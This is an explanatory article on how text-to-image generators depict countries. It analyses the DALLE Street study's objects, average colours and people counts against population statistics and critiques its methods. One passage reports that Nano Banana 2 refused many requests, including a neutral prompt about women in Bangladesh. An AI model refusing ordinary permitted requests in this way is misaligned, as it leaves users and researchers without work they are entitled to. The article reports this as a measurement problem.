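# Country stereotypes in text-to-image generators: colours, clothing and numbers of people compared with population statistics

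## How image generators turn a country name into a picture

A text-to-image generator produces a picture from a written description, called the prompt. When the prompt names a country, the picture usually contains features the user did not ask for, such as a style of dress, a wall colour or a flag. In July 2023 the website BuzzFeed used the generator Midjourney to picture a Barbie doll for every country, about 195 in all. The South Sudan doll carried a gun, the Thailand doll had blonde hair, the Lebanon doll stood on rubble, and the Germany doll wore military-style clothing. Koh reports in *A list of AI-generated Barbies from 'every country' gets blasted on Twitter* that BuzzFeed ran the list with a disclaimer about biases in AI models and soon replaced the South Sudan picture with one without a weapon. The news site Rest of World reported that BuzzFeed later took the whole article down.

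A reader cannot tell from one picture per country whether the gun was an accident or something Midjourney would put in half of its South Sudan dolls. To find out, researchers need to generate many pictures per country and count how often a feature appears for one country compared with others. To judge the result, they also need outside data on how common the feature is in the country itself.

### From prompt to picture

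In many commercial systems, a language model rewrites a prompt such as "a house in Nigeria" before the image generator makes the picture. This step is called prompt revision. *Rewriting Without a Rewriter* (Abdulrahman, Poupart and Kothawade, 2026) gives the example of "a cherry tree in winter", to which the language model adds bare branches, light snow and an overcast sky. Developers use prompt revision because it improves the results. On five sets of prompts that leave something to be inferred, it raised the share of requirements that pictures from the generator SD3.5-Medium met from 37.7% to 50.8%.

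OpenAI's image tool automatically revises developers' prompts, and OpenAI's *Image generation* guide explains where they can read the revised text. Customers who ran the older DALL-E 3 through Microsoft could not turn revision off, according to Microsoft's *Prompt transformation* page. ChatGPT Images 2.0 has a "thinking" mode that can also search the web before it produces the picture, according to OpenAI's *System Card* (2026). *Prompt Revision as a Source of Cultural Bias in Text-to-Image Systems* (2026) traces some of the kangaroos in pictures of Australia to the detail a language model adds when it revises the prompt.

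The text then goes to a text encoder, a model that splits it into words or pieces of words and turns each into an embedding. An embedding is a list of numbers that represents an item, and similar items have similar lists. The numbers for a word depend on the words around it, so "Turkey" in "a street in Turkey" gets a different list from "turkey" in a recipe. Some recent generators use a much larger model as the encoder. The *Qwen-Image-2.0 Technical Report* (2026), for instance, describes an encoder that takes both text and images as input.

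The picture itself starts as random noise. During training, developers take a clean image x₀ and mix it with noise ε in some proportion σ:

x_σ = (1 − σ)·x₀ + σ·ε

At σ = 0 the mixture is the clean image, and at σ = 1 it is pure noise. The network receives the mixture, the value of σ and the encoder's output for the caption, and training adjusts it to predict ε − x₀, the direction from the image to the noise. To make a new picture, the system draws fresh noise at σ = 1 and takes small steps in the opposite direction until σ reaches 0. Most systems do this on a compressed version of the image, and a decoder turns the result into pixels.

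The country name affects each of those steps, because the predicted direction depends on the encoded text. Developers train these networks on captioned images from the web. One public collection, LAION-5B, holds almost 6 billion image-caption pairs. If most captions that mention a country accompany pictures of its festivals and temples, the generated images will tend to show festivals and temples too.

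OpenAI moved away from this design in March 2025. The *Addendum to GPT-4o System Card* (2025) describes the company's successor to DALL-E 3 as autoregressive, which means the model builds the picture piece by piece. It chooses each piece at random, with probabilities that depend on the prompt and the earlier pieces. Both designs involve chance, so they are alike for the purposes of measurement.

### Why one prompt gives many pictures

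Different noise produces a different picture. A prompt therefore fixes a probability distribution over pictures, and each request is one draw from it. Prompt revision adds more randomness, because the language model may rewrite the same prompt differently each time.

Although nobody can write this distribution down, anyone can estimate it by sampling pictures. If k out of n pictures show a turban, then k/n estimates the true share q of turbans, with a standard error of √(q(1 − q)/n). For 100 pictures this is at most five percentage points. After the BuzzFeed episode, Rest of World ran such a test on Midjourney, generating 100 pictures for each combination of five prompts and six countries. Of the 100 pictures for "an Indian person", 92 showed a turban or similar headwear, which gives a 95% confidence interval of about 85% to 96% for the true share. The same calculation for BuzzFeed's one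 South Sudan doll gives an interval of 2.5% to 100%.

An estimate like this holds only for the exact request, and Rest of World used only English prompts. *Investigating Social Bias in Narrative Image Generation* (2026) scored pictures for stereotyped content and found that photographs from Google's Nano Banana 2 scored 17.4 percentage points higher with Korean prompts than with English ones. With English prompts, comics scored 27.5 points higher than photographs.

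Refusals also make it harder to compare generators. In *IMPLICIT-Bench* (2026), an audit of stereotyped defaults, Nano Banana 2 returned no image for 21.2% of all requests and 44.0% of those about race, while GPT Image 2 returned none for only 0.3% of all requests. One prompt that failed on every attempt with Nano Banana 2 was a neutral one about the social environment for women in Bangladesh. Averages for the two generators are therefore based on different sets of prompts, and the share of missing images is highest for the topics that matter most to a study of countries.

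### Embeddings, CLIP and vision-language models

Researchers can label a few hundred pictures by hand. For thousands they mostly rely on software, and two tools come up throughout this literature.

One is CLIP, short for Contrastive Language–Image Pre-training, a model that produces embeddings for images and for texts in the same space. Its training pulled each image towards its own caption and pushed it away from other captions. As a result, a researcher can compare a picture with another picture, or with a phrase. The usual measure is cosine similarity,

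cos(u, v) = u·v / (‖u‖ ‖v‖)

which is 1 when two embeddings point the same way and 0 when they are at right angles. Cosine distance is 1 minus this value.

Bianchi, Kalluri and colleagues (2022), in *Easily Accessible Text-to-Image Generation Amplifies Demographic Stereotypes at Large Scale*, tested which of three continents Stable Diffusion's pictures most resemble when the prompt names no place. They generated 100 pictures of "a front door", and further sets of front doors "in North America", "in Asia" and "in Africa". They averaged the CLIP embeddings for each continent into a single vector, then checked which of the three vectors was closest to each picture from the prompt that named no place. The North American vector was closest for 99% of front doors, 96% of kitchens and 100% of backyards.

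These numbers have two limitations. There was no European vector, so a door in a European style had to count as something else, quite possibly as North American. CLIP, which was used for the measurements, is also a component of Stable Diffusion, so the measurements were not independent of the model.

Cosine values from different encoders are not comparable either. Unrelated items ought to score near 0, but Abdulrahman and colleagues found that embeddings of unrelated words had a cosine of 0.47 in one text encoder, 0.81 in a second and 0.91 in a third. A similarity of 0.8 can therefore indicate a close match in one encoder but be typical of unrelated words in another. Rankings within a single encoder are safer to interpret than the raw values.

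The other tool is the vision-language model, which takes images and text together and answers in words. A researcher can ask it how many people a picture shows, what they are wearing, or how stereotyped the scene is on a scale from 0 to 5. It is quick and flexible, but it makes mistakes, and *IMPLICIT-Bench* documents images on which its two automatic scorers disagreed. A vision-language model has also learned from much the same web images as the generator, so it may also connect turbans with India. If it correctly identifies which country a picture was meant to show, the reason may only be that the two models have the same associations. Results are more reliable where people have checked a sample of the answers.

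### Association, default, bias and stereotype

Writers on this subject often use "bias" for several different things. This reference keeps four terms apart.

A *country association* is a feature that appears more often in images generated for one country than in images generated for others. All 100 of Rest of World's pictures of "an American person" contained a US flag, and none of the pictures of people from the other five countries contained any flag. Comparing the sets of generated images is enough to establish this association, without any facts about the United States.

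A *default image* is what the generator produces when the prompt names no country, or says nothing about a person except their nationality. The North American front doors are an example.

*Statistical bias* is a departure from an even split. OpenAI measured it by submitting prompts such as "a doctor" 20 times each and computing the entropy of the results, which is 0 when everyone falls into one class and 1 when all classes are equally common. Its new model showed men in 79% of pictures of individuals and had an entropy of 0.27, compared with 86% and 0.17 for DALL-E 3. A 79–21 split would give an entropy of about 0.74, so the much lower figure suggests that most prompts produced nearly all men or nearly all women, and that the pooled results look more mixed than what a user would get from a single prompt.

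A *stereotype* is the over-representation of a trait that people believe is typical of a group. Midjourney included a sombrero or similar hat in 99 of 100 pictures of "a Mexican person". Some later studies calculate a stereotype score from how much a trait's share in the pictures exceeds its real-world share.

Almost 80% of Indians are Hindu and just over 14% are Muslim. A generator that showed the two groups equally often would have no statistical bias between them, but it would misrepresent India's population. OpenAI likewise says that its own measure does not imply one correct balance.

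An association can also be accurate, as when Midjourney showed chopsticks with most of its plates of Chinese food. Other associations exaggerate something real. Most of the "Indian person" pictures showed prayer beads and a forehead mark, both signs of Hinduism, while Muslims seemed to be missing altogether. Some associations are false, such as the sets of three chopsticks that often appeared with the food and the Native American-style feathered headdresses on at least two of the "Indian" people.

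### What to compare the pictures with

Calling an association exaggerated or false requires a standard, and researchers have used three.

Official statistics are the most reliable reference values for the traits they cover. A census can provide data on religion, age or household size, but not on how many Mexicans wear sombreros on an ordinary day.

Real photographs cover clothing, colours and objects, but they also have a selection problem, because photographers choose what to shoot and website owners choose what to show. A generator that matched a tourist archive perfectly would still give an odd picture of daily life.

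Residents' judgements can pick up errors that the other two miss. Siu Yan Ho, who researches Chinese food culture in Hong Kong, told Rest of World that an odd number of chopsticks is extremely inauspicious. Doyin Atewologun, who heads a consultancy, noticed that the "Nigerian" clothes belonged to no particular Nigerian group. However, residents may disagree with one another, and two experts are too few to represent residents in general.

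Bianchi and colleagues had already tried the first two standards on a small scale. They compared Stable Diffusion's pictures of occupations with US labour statistics. The CLIP method classified 99% of the pictured software developers as white, while 56% of actual US software developers identified as white. They also noted that Google Image Search could find an African man in front of an ornate house, whereas Stable Diffusion, given "an African man and his mansion", produced a simple hut or a broken structure. In their best-known country example, the American man has a shiny new car and the Ethiopian and Iraqi men have broken-down ones. This is weaker evidence, because the paper shows two random pictures per prompt and gives no count.

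### Generators in use and generators audited

The systems in these early studies are largely gone. OpenAI scheduled DALL-E 2 and DALL-E 3 for retirement on 12 May 2026, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI’s new image model reasons before it draws* (2026). Much of the country research relies on published figures for DALL-E 3, which are now historical. In late 2026 OpenAI offers two versions of GPT-Image-2.6, called Flare and Sunburst in its *GPT-Image-2.6 prompting guide*. Google's current line is Google DeepMind's *Nano Banana*. Meta also has a new generator, which Schwartz (2026) tested against OpenAI's and Google's in *I made Meta AI, ChatGPT, and Nano Banana 2 compete*. Other models, such as FLUX.2-klein, can be downloaded by anyone. People make more than 3 billion images a week with OpenAI's models alone, by the company's count in *OpenAI launches ChatGPT Images 2.5 with faster generation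 and precise editing* (2026).

Audits lag behind the latest image generators. The newest models tested in *IMPLICIT-Bench* and *Investigating Social Bias in Narrative Image Generation* are GPT Image 2 and Nano Banana 2, and OpenAI has made two more releases since. Both papers cover social groups in general rather than focusing on countries. The 2026 study of prompt revision compares countries, but it tests DALL-E 3, GPT-Image and Google's older Imagen.

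The companies' own documents provide little of the missing information. In March 2025, OpenAI published figures on the gender and race of the people in its pictures. The *ChatGPT Images 2.5 System Card* (2026) reports how often the system blocks sexual, hateful or violent images, but has no figures on who appears in the images it doesn't block.

*OASIS Uncovers* (2025) tested FLUX.1 and Stable Diffusion 3, both far more realistic than the models of 2022, and still found widespread stereotypes. In its opening example, the prompt "A photo of an Iranian person" produced pictures that overwhelmingly showed beards, turbans and religious dress.

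## Objects and colours averaged by country

Counting particular items, such as turbans or sombreros, misses anything researchers didn't think to look for. They can also list everything that a large set of pictures shows, then pick out the objects and colours that distinguish one country's pictures from the rest. *Crossroads of Continents* (Mukherjee, Zhu and Anastasopoulos, 2024) did this with DALLE Street, a set of 9,935 DALL-E 3 images covering 67 countries and ten kinds of household scene. Anyone who uses this method on a newer generator will face the same problems with it.

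### The pictures and the people who judged them

The ten scenes are cars, drinking vessels, family snapshots, front doors, homes, kitchens, plates of food, social drinks, wall decorations and wardrobes. They come from Dollar Street, a collection of photographs of everyday objects and rooms, with a focus on poor and remote places. Mukherjee and colleagues selected 4,137 of these photographs from 63 countries. Their own set covers the same countries plus Bulgaria, Greece, Latvia and Lithuania, which they added to match new members of their pool of annotators.

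Every request to DALL-E 3 used the template "A typical scene of {category} in {country}, culturally accurate and detailed." The researchers used both of DALL-E 3's styles, "vivid" for dramatic, hyper-real pictures and "natural" for plainer ones. Ten pictures in each style for every scene and country would have made 13,400, but content filters and a limited budget reduced the total to 9,935, or about 148 per country and 15 per scene within a country. A share estimated from 148 pictures has a standard error of at most four percentage points, compared with up to 13 points for 15 pictures. Estimates for all pictures of Greece are therefore much more precise than estimates for pictures of Greek kitchens.

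Fourteen people judged a sample of about 300 pictures. All lived in the United States, were aged 25 to 40, and came from university computer science labs or the researchers' social circles. In one task they made up to five guesses about where each picture was set. On average they got the country right for 19% of pictures, the United Nations subregion (such as Western Africa) for 43% and the continent for 77%. In the other task they knew the country, and rated from 1 to 5 how far they agreed that the picture was one possible typical representation of it. Only 2 of 304 pictures met with disagreement.

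The ratings in that second result show that the pictures match what these 14 people expect of a country, but not whether the pictures are accurate. Under the instructions, a stereotyped picture counted as appropriate, so a Mexican kitchen full of sombreros would have scored well.

The gap between the two tasks suggests that much of what DALL-E 3 added was regional rather than national. The *Supplementary Material* to the conference version of Mukherjee, Zhu and Anastasopoulos (2025) lists three visual clues from the annotators for each country, such as baguette, cheese and wine for France, and rice, black people and palm trees for Liberia. For 8 of the 16 sub-Saharan countries, one clue is that the people are black, dark-skinned or African, which does little to distinguish Malawi from Ghana. None of the clues for European countries is about skin colour.

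Two vision-language models also guessed the subregion of both the generated pictures and the Dollar Street photographs. LLaVA, an open model, was right for 78% of the DALL-E 3 pictures but only 37% of the photographs. OpenAI's GPT-4V was right for 56% and 36%, counting refusals as errors. The generated pictures apparently contain stronger regional cues than photographs of the same ten scenes. The size of the gap is uncertain because LLaVA may share some of DALL-E 3's associations and the two sets have different mixes of countries.

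### From a picture to a list of objects

To build the inventory, Mukherjee and colleagues asked GPT-4V to list the items in the foreground and background of each picture, with their colours and numbers. They also asked it to describe people's clothing and headgear, the architectural style of buildings and the exact dish when food appeared. The study's counts of people came from the same request. A language model, GPT-4 Turbo, then condensed each description into short entries such as "red apple" or "blue car". The researchers call these entries artefacts, a term that here covers any object, garment, dish or plant.

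A weakness of the condensing step is that GPT-4 Turbo's instructions included the name of the country and the scene. If GPT-4V described a long patterned robe and the instructions named Cameroon, GPT-4 Turbo might well write "kaftan". Part of the association would then come from the labelling and not from DALL-E 3. Repeating the step on some of the descriptions without the country name would show how large this effect is, but the study did not do this.

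The researchers also capped each GPT-4V reply at 300 tokens, or roughly 200 English words. Each reply had to cover objects, colours, numbers, clothes and brief recipes, so lists for crowded scenes may stop early, and anything that tends to come last would be under-counted.

Three people checked the artefact lists for 100 pictures. They marked which listed artefacts they could see in each picture and whether those artefacts were culturally relevant to the country, and they judged more than half relevant. The analysis kept only cases in which an annotator had marked at least two artefacts as present, so a picture whose list was mostly wrong would have dropped out. The researchers drew the artefacts for this check at random from each picture's list, so the result describes the listed artefacts as a whole rather than the smaller group that the study later flags as distinctive.

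### Scoring how distinctive an object is

A raw count would put chairs and tables at the top of every country's list. Mukherjee and colleagues therefore used tf-idf, a score from document search that is high for an item frequent in one country's images and rare in those of other countries. A common version is

score = tf × ln(N / df)

where tf is the number of times the object appears in the country's pictures, N is the number of countries, and df is the number of countries whose pictures contain the object at all. The table below applies it to four invented countries with 100 pictures each.

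| Object | A | B | C | D | df | ln(4/df) | Highest score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chair | 80 | 75 | 90 | 85 | 4 | 0 | 0 |
| Palm tree | 40 | 30 | 0 | 0 | 2 | 0.69 | 27.7 (A) |
| Windmill | 0 | 0 | 0 | 25 | 1 | 1.39 | 34.7 (D) |
| Mailbox | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1.39 | 1.4 (C) |

Chairs score zero because they appear in every country's pictures. Windmills score higher than palm trees, although palm trees appear more often, because only country D's pictures contain windmills. A single picture can also change a score a lot. If a windmill appeared in just one of country A's pictures, df would rise to 2 and the windmill's score for D would drop from 34.7 to 17.3.

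A tf-idf score depends on which countries are in the comparison. Austria's distinctive artefacts in DALLE Street include the dirndl, a traditional dress that people also wear in southern Germany. Germany is not one of the 67 countries. If it were, the dirndl would probably have been less distinctive of Austria.

The results also depend on wording. If GPT-4 Turbo writes "sari" for one picture and "saree" for another, the software counts two objects. When adjectives are included, a "blue wooden door" may occur in only one country and so get a high rarity score, even though every country has doors.

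### What the inventory contains

The inventory has 18,212 entries with adjectives and 10,035 without. The study calls them more than 18,000 "unique" artefacts, but the total is the sum of the 67 countries' separate lists, so an object on 40 lists counts 40 times. "Country–artefact pairs" would be more accurate. The lists are similar in length, from 244 entries for Lebanon and Russia to 312 for Indonesia.

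To find the strongest associations, Mukherjee and colleagues flagged every pair whose score was more than one standard deviation from the mean of all scores. The limits were 0.47 and 3.01, which implies a mean of 1.74 and a standard deviation of 1.27. They flagged 4,019 of the 18,212 pairs (22%).

One standard deviation is a loose limit. If scores followed a bell curve, 32% would fall outside it, however similar the countries were. The rule picks out the more extreme scores in any collection without testing whether they are more extreme than chance would produce. A limit of two standard deviations would flag about 5% of scores on a bell curve, but it would have the same flaw.

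The lower limit is also a problem, because an object scores below 0.47 when it is common to most countries or hardly present in the country in question. The study includes these pairs in the 4,019 and describes them as strongly correlated with a country, which is close to the opposite of what a low score means. It doesn't count the high scores separately, so the number of distinctive objects is unknown. Mukherjee and colleagues note that someone would still have to remove ordinary words such as "table", "mailbox" and "dresses" by hand.

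An object may get a high score even if GPT-4V named it only once, in a single picture. The study describes its formula only in words, so the exact scale is uncertain. In the version given above, the logarithm for an object found in just one of 67 countries is ln 67, or 4.2, so one mention is enough to pass the upper limit of 3.01.

Holtermann, Schneider and Lauscher (2026), in *SoS*, used a method that handles rare words better. They studied how the language of a prompt changes the picture, using a vision-language model to describe images from seven generators. For each word, they calculated the ratio of its odds of appearing for one prompt language to its odds for the others, then divided the logarithm of that ratio by its standard error. A simplified version of this calculation on the invented table, with 0.5 added to each count to avoid dividing by zero, gives 3.7 for the 25 windmills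 and 1.3 for the one mailbox. Only the windmill passes the usual threshold of 1.96.

Holtermann and colleagues also report how often their distinctive words occur. For example, Stable Diffusion put trees in more than 68% of its pictures for Finnish prompts. Mukherjee and colleagues don't publish such shares. Their examples for Bolivia include llamas and chullos (knitted hats with earflaps), but without the shares, readers can't tell whether a chullo appears in 5% or 95% of the Bolivian pictures, or compare the pictures with real life in Bolivia.

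The choice of scenes also affects the list. Three of the ten scenes are about food or drink, which helps explain why the examples include so many foods, such as camembert for France, injera (a sourdough flatbread) for Ethiopia and pho for Vietnam. Scenes of offices, bus stops and classrooms would have produced different associations for each country.

Some of the annotators' clues look like mistakes by DALL-E 3 or by the annotators. One of the three clues for Pakistan is a sombrero. Buddhism is among the clues for Indonesia, where most people are Muslim.

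Newer generators still depict objects differently by country. According to *GeoDiv* (2026), FLUX.1 usually shows cars on paved surfaces but tends to show cars in Nigeria and Egypt on unpaved ones.

### Three countries that are not in the data

The study's table of example associations covers 27 countries, including Germany (Oktoberfest, bratwurst, dirndl), Japan (kimono, sushi, tatami) and Morocco (tagine, kaftan, mint tea). These three countries do not appear in the list of 67 countries or the table of artefact counts.

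The numbers of pictures also indicate that no other countries in these regions were included. DALLE Street has 594 pictures for Western Europe, or about 149 each for Austria, France, the Netherlands and Switzerland, which is almost exactly the overall average of 148 per country. The 438 pictures for Eastern Asia come to 146 each for China, Mongolia and South Korea, and the 289 for Northern Africa come to about 145 each for Egypt and Tunisia.

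The three countries appear without explanation in both the 2024 paper and the 2025 supplement. They may be left over from an earlier list of countries. The 2024 paper has a similar slip in a figure caption, which includes Oman among the countries covered although it is not on the list. A person or a language model may instead have filled in some of the table from general knowledge. Oktoberfest, Thanksgiving and Togo's Yam Festival would be hard to identify in a picture of a kitchen or a car, and the toga listed for Greece was Roman dress. A note with the table warns that the associations come from model output and may be inaccurate. The entries are safer to treat as illustrations than as findings about DALL-E 3.

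### The average colour of a country

Mukherjee and colleagues measured colours directly from the pixels. A digital picture stores the amounts of red, green and blue in each pixel, usually as numbers from 0 to 255. Averaging each colour's numbers over a whole picture gives its mean RGB. The researchers averaged these values over all pictures of each country, then subtracted the average over all pictures in the set.

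Here is the calculation for three invented countries with two pictures each:

| Country | Picture 1 | Picture 2 | Country mean | Difference from overall mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | (100, 120, 180) | (120, 140, 200) | (110, 130, 190) | (−20, +10, +60) |
| B | (170, 120, 90) | (150, 100, 70) | (160, 110, 80) | (+30, −10, −50) |
| C | (130, 130, 130) | (110, 110, 110) | (120, 120, 120) | (−10, 0, −10) |

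The overall mean is (130, 120, 130). Country A leans towards blue and country B towards red. Country C's pictures are pure grey, but its differences for red and blue are negative because the overall mean has slightly more of both than of green. The differences therefore show how a country compares with the others in the set, not whether its pictures look red or blue.

In DALLE Street, images of Greece leaned strongly towards blue and green, while those of the Netherlands, Indonesia and Burkina Faso leaned towards red. Based on the pictures, Mukherjee and colleagues suggest that Greece's blue comes from the sea and from blue decorations and patterns, and the Dutch red from tulip fields. Their object lists also link tulips with the Netherlands. They also suggest that the colours may come from travel websites in the training data, which tend to show a country as more vibrant than its residents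 see it.

They tested none of these explanations. The one for Greece has some support from the annotators, whose clues were "blue and white", the sea and olives. The printed clues for the Netherlands are a windmill, cheese and Dutch clothing, but not tulips. A high red value can also come from the colour orange, or from brick and wood. The clues for Burkina Faso include dryness and straw baskets, so dry earth and straw could be responsible there. Brown skin also has more red than blue, and the method includes faces in the average.

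The existing data allow a first test of whether tulip fields explain the Dutch red. If they do, the red should be strong in pictures of homes and cars, where fields can appear in the background, and weak in pictures of wardrobes and plates of food. Averaging the colours separately for each of the ten scenes would check this, although 15 pictures per scene is a small sample.

As with the objects, the researchers used one standard deviation as the threshold for a strong association. If the values followed a bell curve, about 21 of the 67 countries would fall outside that range for each of red, green and blue. These lists would overlap, because a bright picture is high in all three. Still, many countries would appear to be associated with a colour even if DALL-E 3 treated them all alike. To rule this out, a researcher could shuffle the country labels among the 9,935 pictures many times and record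 how often a random group is as blue as the Greek pictures.

### What an average colour leaves out

Averaging cancels out opposite colours. A picture that is half pure blue (0, 0, 255) and half pure yellow (255, 255, 0) has a mean of (127.5, 127.5, 127.5), which is mid-grey. A country whose pictures are full of bright, varied textiles could therefore get the same average as one whose pictures show bare concrete. The method can only detect colours that are not cancelled out by their opposites, so it is likely to detect a large single-coloured background, such as a sea, more easily than a mix of many colours.

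RGB distances also differ from the differences people perceive. Adding 60 to either the green or the blue value of a mid-grey (120, 120, 120) produces the same RGB distance. On a standard scale of perceived lightness from 0 to 100, however, the green change raises the grey from about 50 to 68, while the blue change raises it only to about 53. Colour differences with equal RGB values on a chart may therefore look quite unequal.

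A bigger problem for interpretation is that the average combines scenery, lighting and objects. Suppose sea and sky have a blue value of 200 in every country, and everything else has a value of 100. If sea and sky fill 10% of the average picture, the overall blue value is 110. If they fill 25% of the Greek pictures, Greece's value is 125, which is 15 points higher even if the pictures show no blue doors, plates or dresses. A warm sunset over an African village would raise the red value in the same way, whatever the people were wearing.

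The prompt also makes the results harder to interpret. The researchers asked for a "typical" and "culturally accurate" scene, so a generator that produces blue shutters for Greece is partly following instructions. A prompt such as "a kitchen in Greece" would show what DALL-E 3 adds without those instructions. Prompt revision can also introduce colour words. In *Prompt Revision as a Source of Cultural Bias in Text-to-Image Systems*, the words that distinguish Spain's revised prompts include "terracotta" and "whitewash".

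The mix of styles and scenes could also shift a country's averages. Vivid pictures probably have stronger colours than natural ones, and outdoor scenes contain more sky than pictures of wardrobes. About a quarter of the planned pictures are missing because of content filters and the budget, so the mix may differ between countries. Averaging within each combination of style and scene first, then weighting the combinations equally, would fix this.

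The study has no colour averages for real photographs. Real pictures of Greek homes may well contain more blue than those of Austrian homes, and without these averages we can't tell whether DALL-E 3 exaggerates the difference. Mukherjee and colleagues had Dollar Street photographs of the same ten scenes and could have run the same calculation on them, at least for the Netherlands. They had no photographs of Greece, their clearest case, because it is one of the four countries they added.

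### A better way to measure colour

Many colour researchers use CIELAB, a colour space designed so that distances between colours match perceived differences more closely than in RGB. It has one coordinate for lightness (L*), one from green to red (a*) and one from blue to yellow (b*). Because lightness is separate, a country with bright pictures no longer scores higher on every colour.

CIELAB also has approximate thresholds for the colour differences people can see. *Shedding Light* (2026), a test of how well image models handle lighting, measures differences on a* and b* alone and treats a distance of 1 as just noticeable, 3 as noticeable and anything above 6 as significant. Reporting a country's colour difference in these units would show whether a viewer could see it, which Mukherjee and colleagues' band of one standard deviation can't do.

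A technique from the same study might help to separate the effect of lighting from that of objects. The researchers prompted image models to generate a grey ball in a photographed scene, and attributed any tint on the ball to the model's estimate of the light. Adding a ball to generated pictures of Greece and Burkina Faso could indicate how much of each country's colour comes from warm or cool light. Nobody appears to have tried this by country, and the result would depend on how well the model that adds the ball estimates the light.

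Separating the parts of a picture is just as important. *A Proxy-Based Method for Measuring Racial Disparities in Text-to-Image Generators* (2026) uses a neural network to find the skin pixels, averages only those, and converts the result to CIELAB. It then combines a* and b* into a hue angle, on which 0° is red, 90° yellow, 180° green and 270° blue. The average is less misleading here because the pixels within a region have similar colours. In *Color statistics of images created by generative AI*, Wang, Webster and Joyce (2025) analysed objects separately from backgrounds in images from three generators, using distributions of hue, lightness and chroma (the strength of a colour) instead of a single average. They compared these images with real images in general and did not compare countries.

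With separate regions, a researcher could split a country's colour difference into two parts. Let a_r be the share of the overall picture area that region r covers, and m_r its mean colour, and let a′_r and m′_r be the same quantities for one country. The country's difference from the overall mean is then

Σ (a′_r − a_r)·m_r + Σ a′_r·(m′_r − m_r)

The first sum reflects changes in how much space each region takes up, such as extra sea. The second reflects colour changes within regions, such as bluer doors. In the invented Greek example, the first sum is 15 and the second is 0.

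Comparisons with photographs also need care, because collections of photographs can differ in colour even when they show the same place. *Decoding Tourist Perception in Historic Urban Quarters with Multimodal Social Media Data* (2025) compared the colours of building façades in Shanghai in social media photos and street-view images. Greens and blues were more prominent in the social media photos, while the street-view images had more orange and yellow. The study links this difference to people editing their photos to look brighter and cooler. Holiday photos of Greece might likewise be bluer than the streets, so using them for comparison could make a generator that overuses blue seem more accurate than it is. Comparing the generated pictures with two collections of photographs would show how much the conclusion depends on the choice of collection.

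### More recent colour findings

Most newer measurements of colour in generated pictures group the pictures by something other than country. Holtermann and colleagues come closest to grouping by country, with prompts about people from 171 cultural identities, such as "a photo of a German person". They translated the prompts into 14 languages and extracted the eight most prominent colours from the pictures. Keeping the colours separate avoids the blue-and-yellow problem. Pictures for prompts in European languages tended to be darker than those for prompts in Chinese or Hindi.

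That result is about the language of the prompt, not the country in the picture. The measure of brightness is also crude, because it is the largest of a colour's red, green and blue values, so pure blue counts as as bright as white. Still, the result suggests that DALLE Street's colour averages, which come only from English prompts, might change if someone repeated the study in Greek or Dutch.

TechRadar's *Tired of that yellow tint in ChatGPT images?* describes a general yellow tint in ChatGPT's pictures and offers a script to remove it, but does not measure it. A tint that affects all countries equally would largely cancel out when a researcher subtracts the overall average, but it would make every country look too yellow in a comparison with photographs or another generator.

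## The number of people shown, compared with population density and household size

DALL-E 3 puts more people into a scene for some countries than for others, even when only the country's name in the prompt changes. Mukherjee and colleagues noticed this while building DALLE Street and sorted the pictures into three groups (fewer than 5 people, 5 to 10, and more than 10). They then checked whether the groups match how crowded the countries are.

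Official statistics should be more useful here than they were for objects and colours, because governments count people far more carefully than items such as kimonos or blue shutters. The difficulty is deciding which statistic is relevant to the number of people shown in an image of a kitchen.

### Counting people with GPT-4V

The counts come from the same GPT-4V descriptions as the list of objects. The researchers told GPT-4V to give the exact number of each item if there were fewer than 10, and otherwise to write "more than 10". GPT-4V might list one person as a man, another as a woman and a group behind them as people, so the researchers merged such words before assigning each picture to a bucket.

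A picture of exactly ten people could fall into either of two buckets, depending on how GPT-4V listed them. If it listed them as one group, the instruction required it to report "more than 10", which puts the picture in the highest bucket. If it listed them as six men and four women, the sum is 10, which puts the picture in the middle bucket. Such pictures are probably rare, so this should have little effect on the results.

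Merging words could cause larger errors. If a description contains "people: 4" as well as "man: 1" and "woman: 1", adding the numbers gives six, although the man and woman may be two of the four. One of the ten scenes is family snapshots, and a picture of framed photographs on a wall could contain dozens of faces. The length limit on GPT-4V's replies could instead lower the count, by cutting off a description before it mentions the people in the background.

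The lowest bucket, fewer than 5 people, also includes both an empty kitchen and a kitchen with two parents and two children. Images of wardrobes, front doors and plates of food need no people. If DALL-E 3 usually left Swedish kitchens empty and put a family of four in Peruvian ones, the buckets would not show the difference.

Three people marked 100 randomly sampled counts as true or false, and Mukherjee and colleagues describe the counts as generally consistent. This check supports the overall distribution across the buckets more than the comparison between continents, because African countries account for about 27% of DALLE Street and a random sample of 100 pictures would include only about 27 from Africa. Even if all 27 counts were right, the true error rate for African pictures could be as high as 10%. GPT-4V may itself associate some countries with crowds, and checking for this would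 require a larger sample from each continent, with separate error rates.

### Crowds in African pictures, few people in European ones

Most pictures fall into the lowest or highest bucket. Pictures of African countries tend to show more than 10 people, and those of European countries fewer than 5. Mukherjee and colleagues describe this tendency in words and charts but give no average for each continent. They have released the images and code, so others can calculate exact shares for each country.

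In the main text, the researchers say that the counts of people often misrepresent actual population densities. In the appendix, they note that the order of the countries differs from population statistics, but they decline to draw correlations. The appendix's claim is easier to defend, because "misrepresent" implies that a picture of a kitchen ought to reflect population density.

An earlier version of the paper, written before the counts were checked, was more cautious about the whole result. It warned that GPT-4V might have miscounted and recommended taking the numbers "with a grain of salt". It also noted that China and India did not have the most pictures in the highest bucket, despite their much higher population densities.

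China, however, is a poor example of a crowded country. It has 1.4 billion people but only 148 per square kilometre, according to Statistics Times' *List of Countries by population density* (2025), which uses United Nations population figures. Six of the 18 African countries in DALLE Street are more densely populated than China: Burundi, Ghana, Malawi, Nigeria, Rwanda and Togo. India, at 492 people per square kilometre, is denser than all of them except Burundi and Rwanda.

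Population density cannot explain the gap between the continents in the number of people shown. DALLE Street also has 18 European countries, counting Russia. The median density is 101 people per square kilometre for the African countries and 91 for the European ones. If someone picked one country from each group at random, the African country would be denser 56% of the time, close to the 50% expected if the groups did not differ. A generator that followed population density would therefore produce almost no difference between the two continents.

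### Which statistic applies to a kitchen

Total population is the easiest figure to rule out as a benchmark for how many people an image should show. Nigeria has about 238 million people and Rwanda about 15 million, but that is no reason to expect 16 times as many people in a Nigerian kitchen. Splitting a country in two would halve its population without changing the number of people in each kitchen.

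Population density has a similar flaw. The World Bank's *Metadata Glossary* defines it as midyear population divided by land area, and land area includes deserts, forests and tundra. Canada has 4.4 people per square kilometre because so much of it is nearly empty, but the empty land doesn't affect how many people are in a kitchen in Toronto. Density could be relevant to pictures of streets, though the density around the average resident's home would be a better figure even for those. None of the ten scenes in DALLE Street is a street, although the pictures of cars, homes and front doors may include one.

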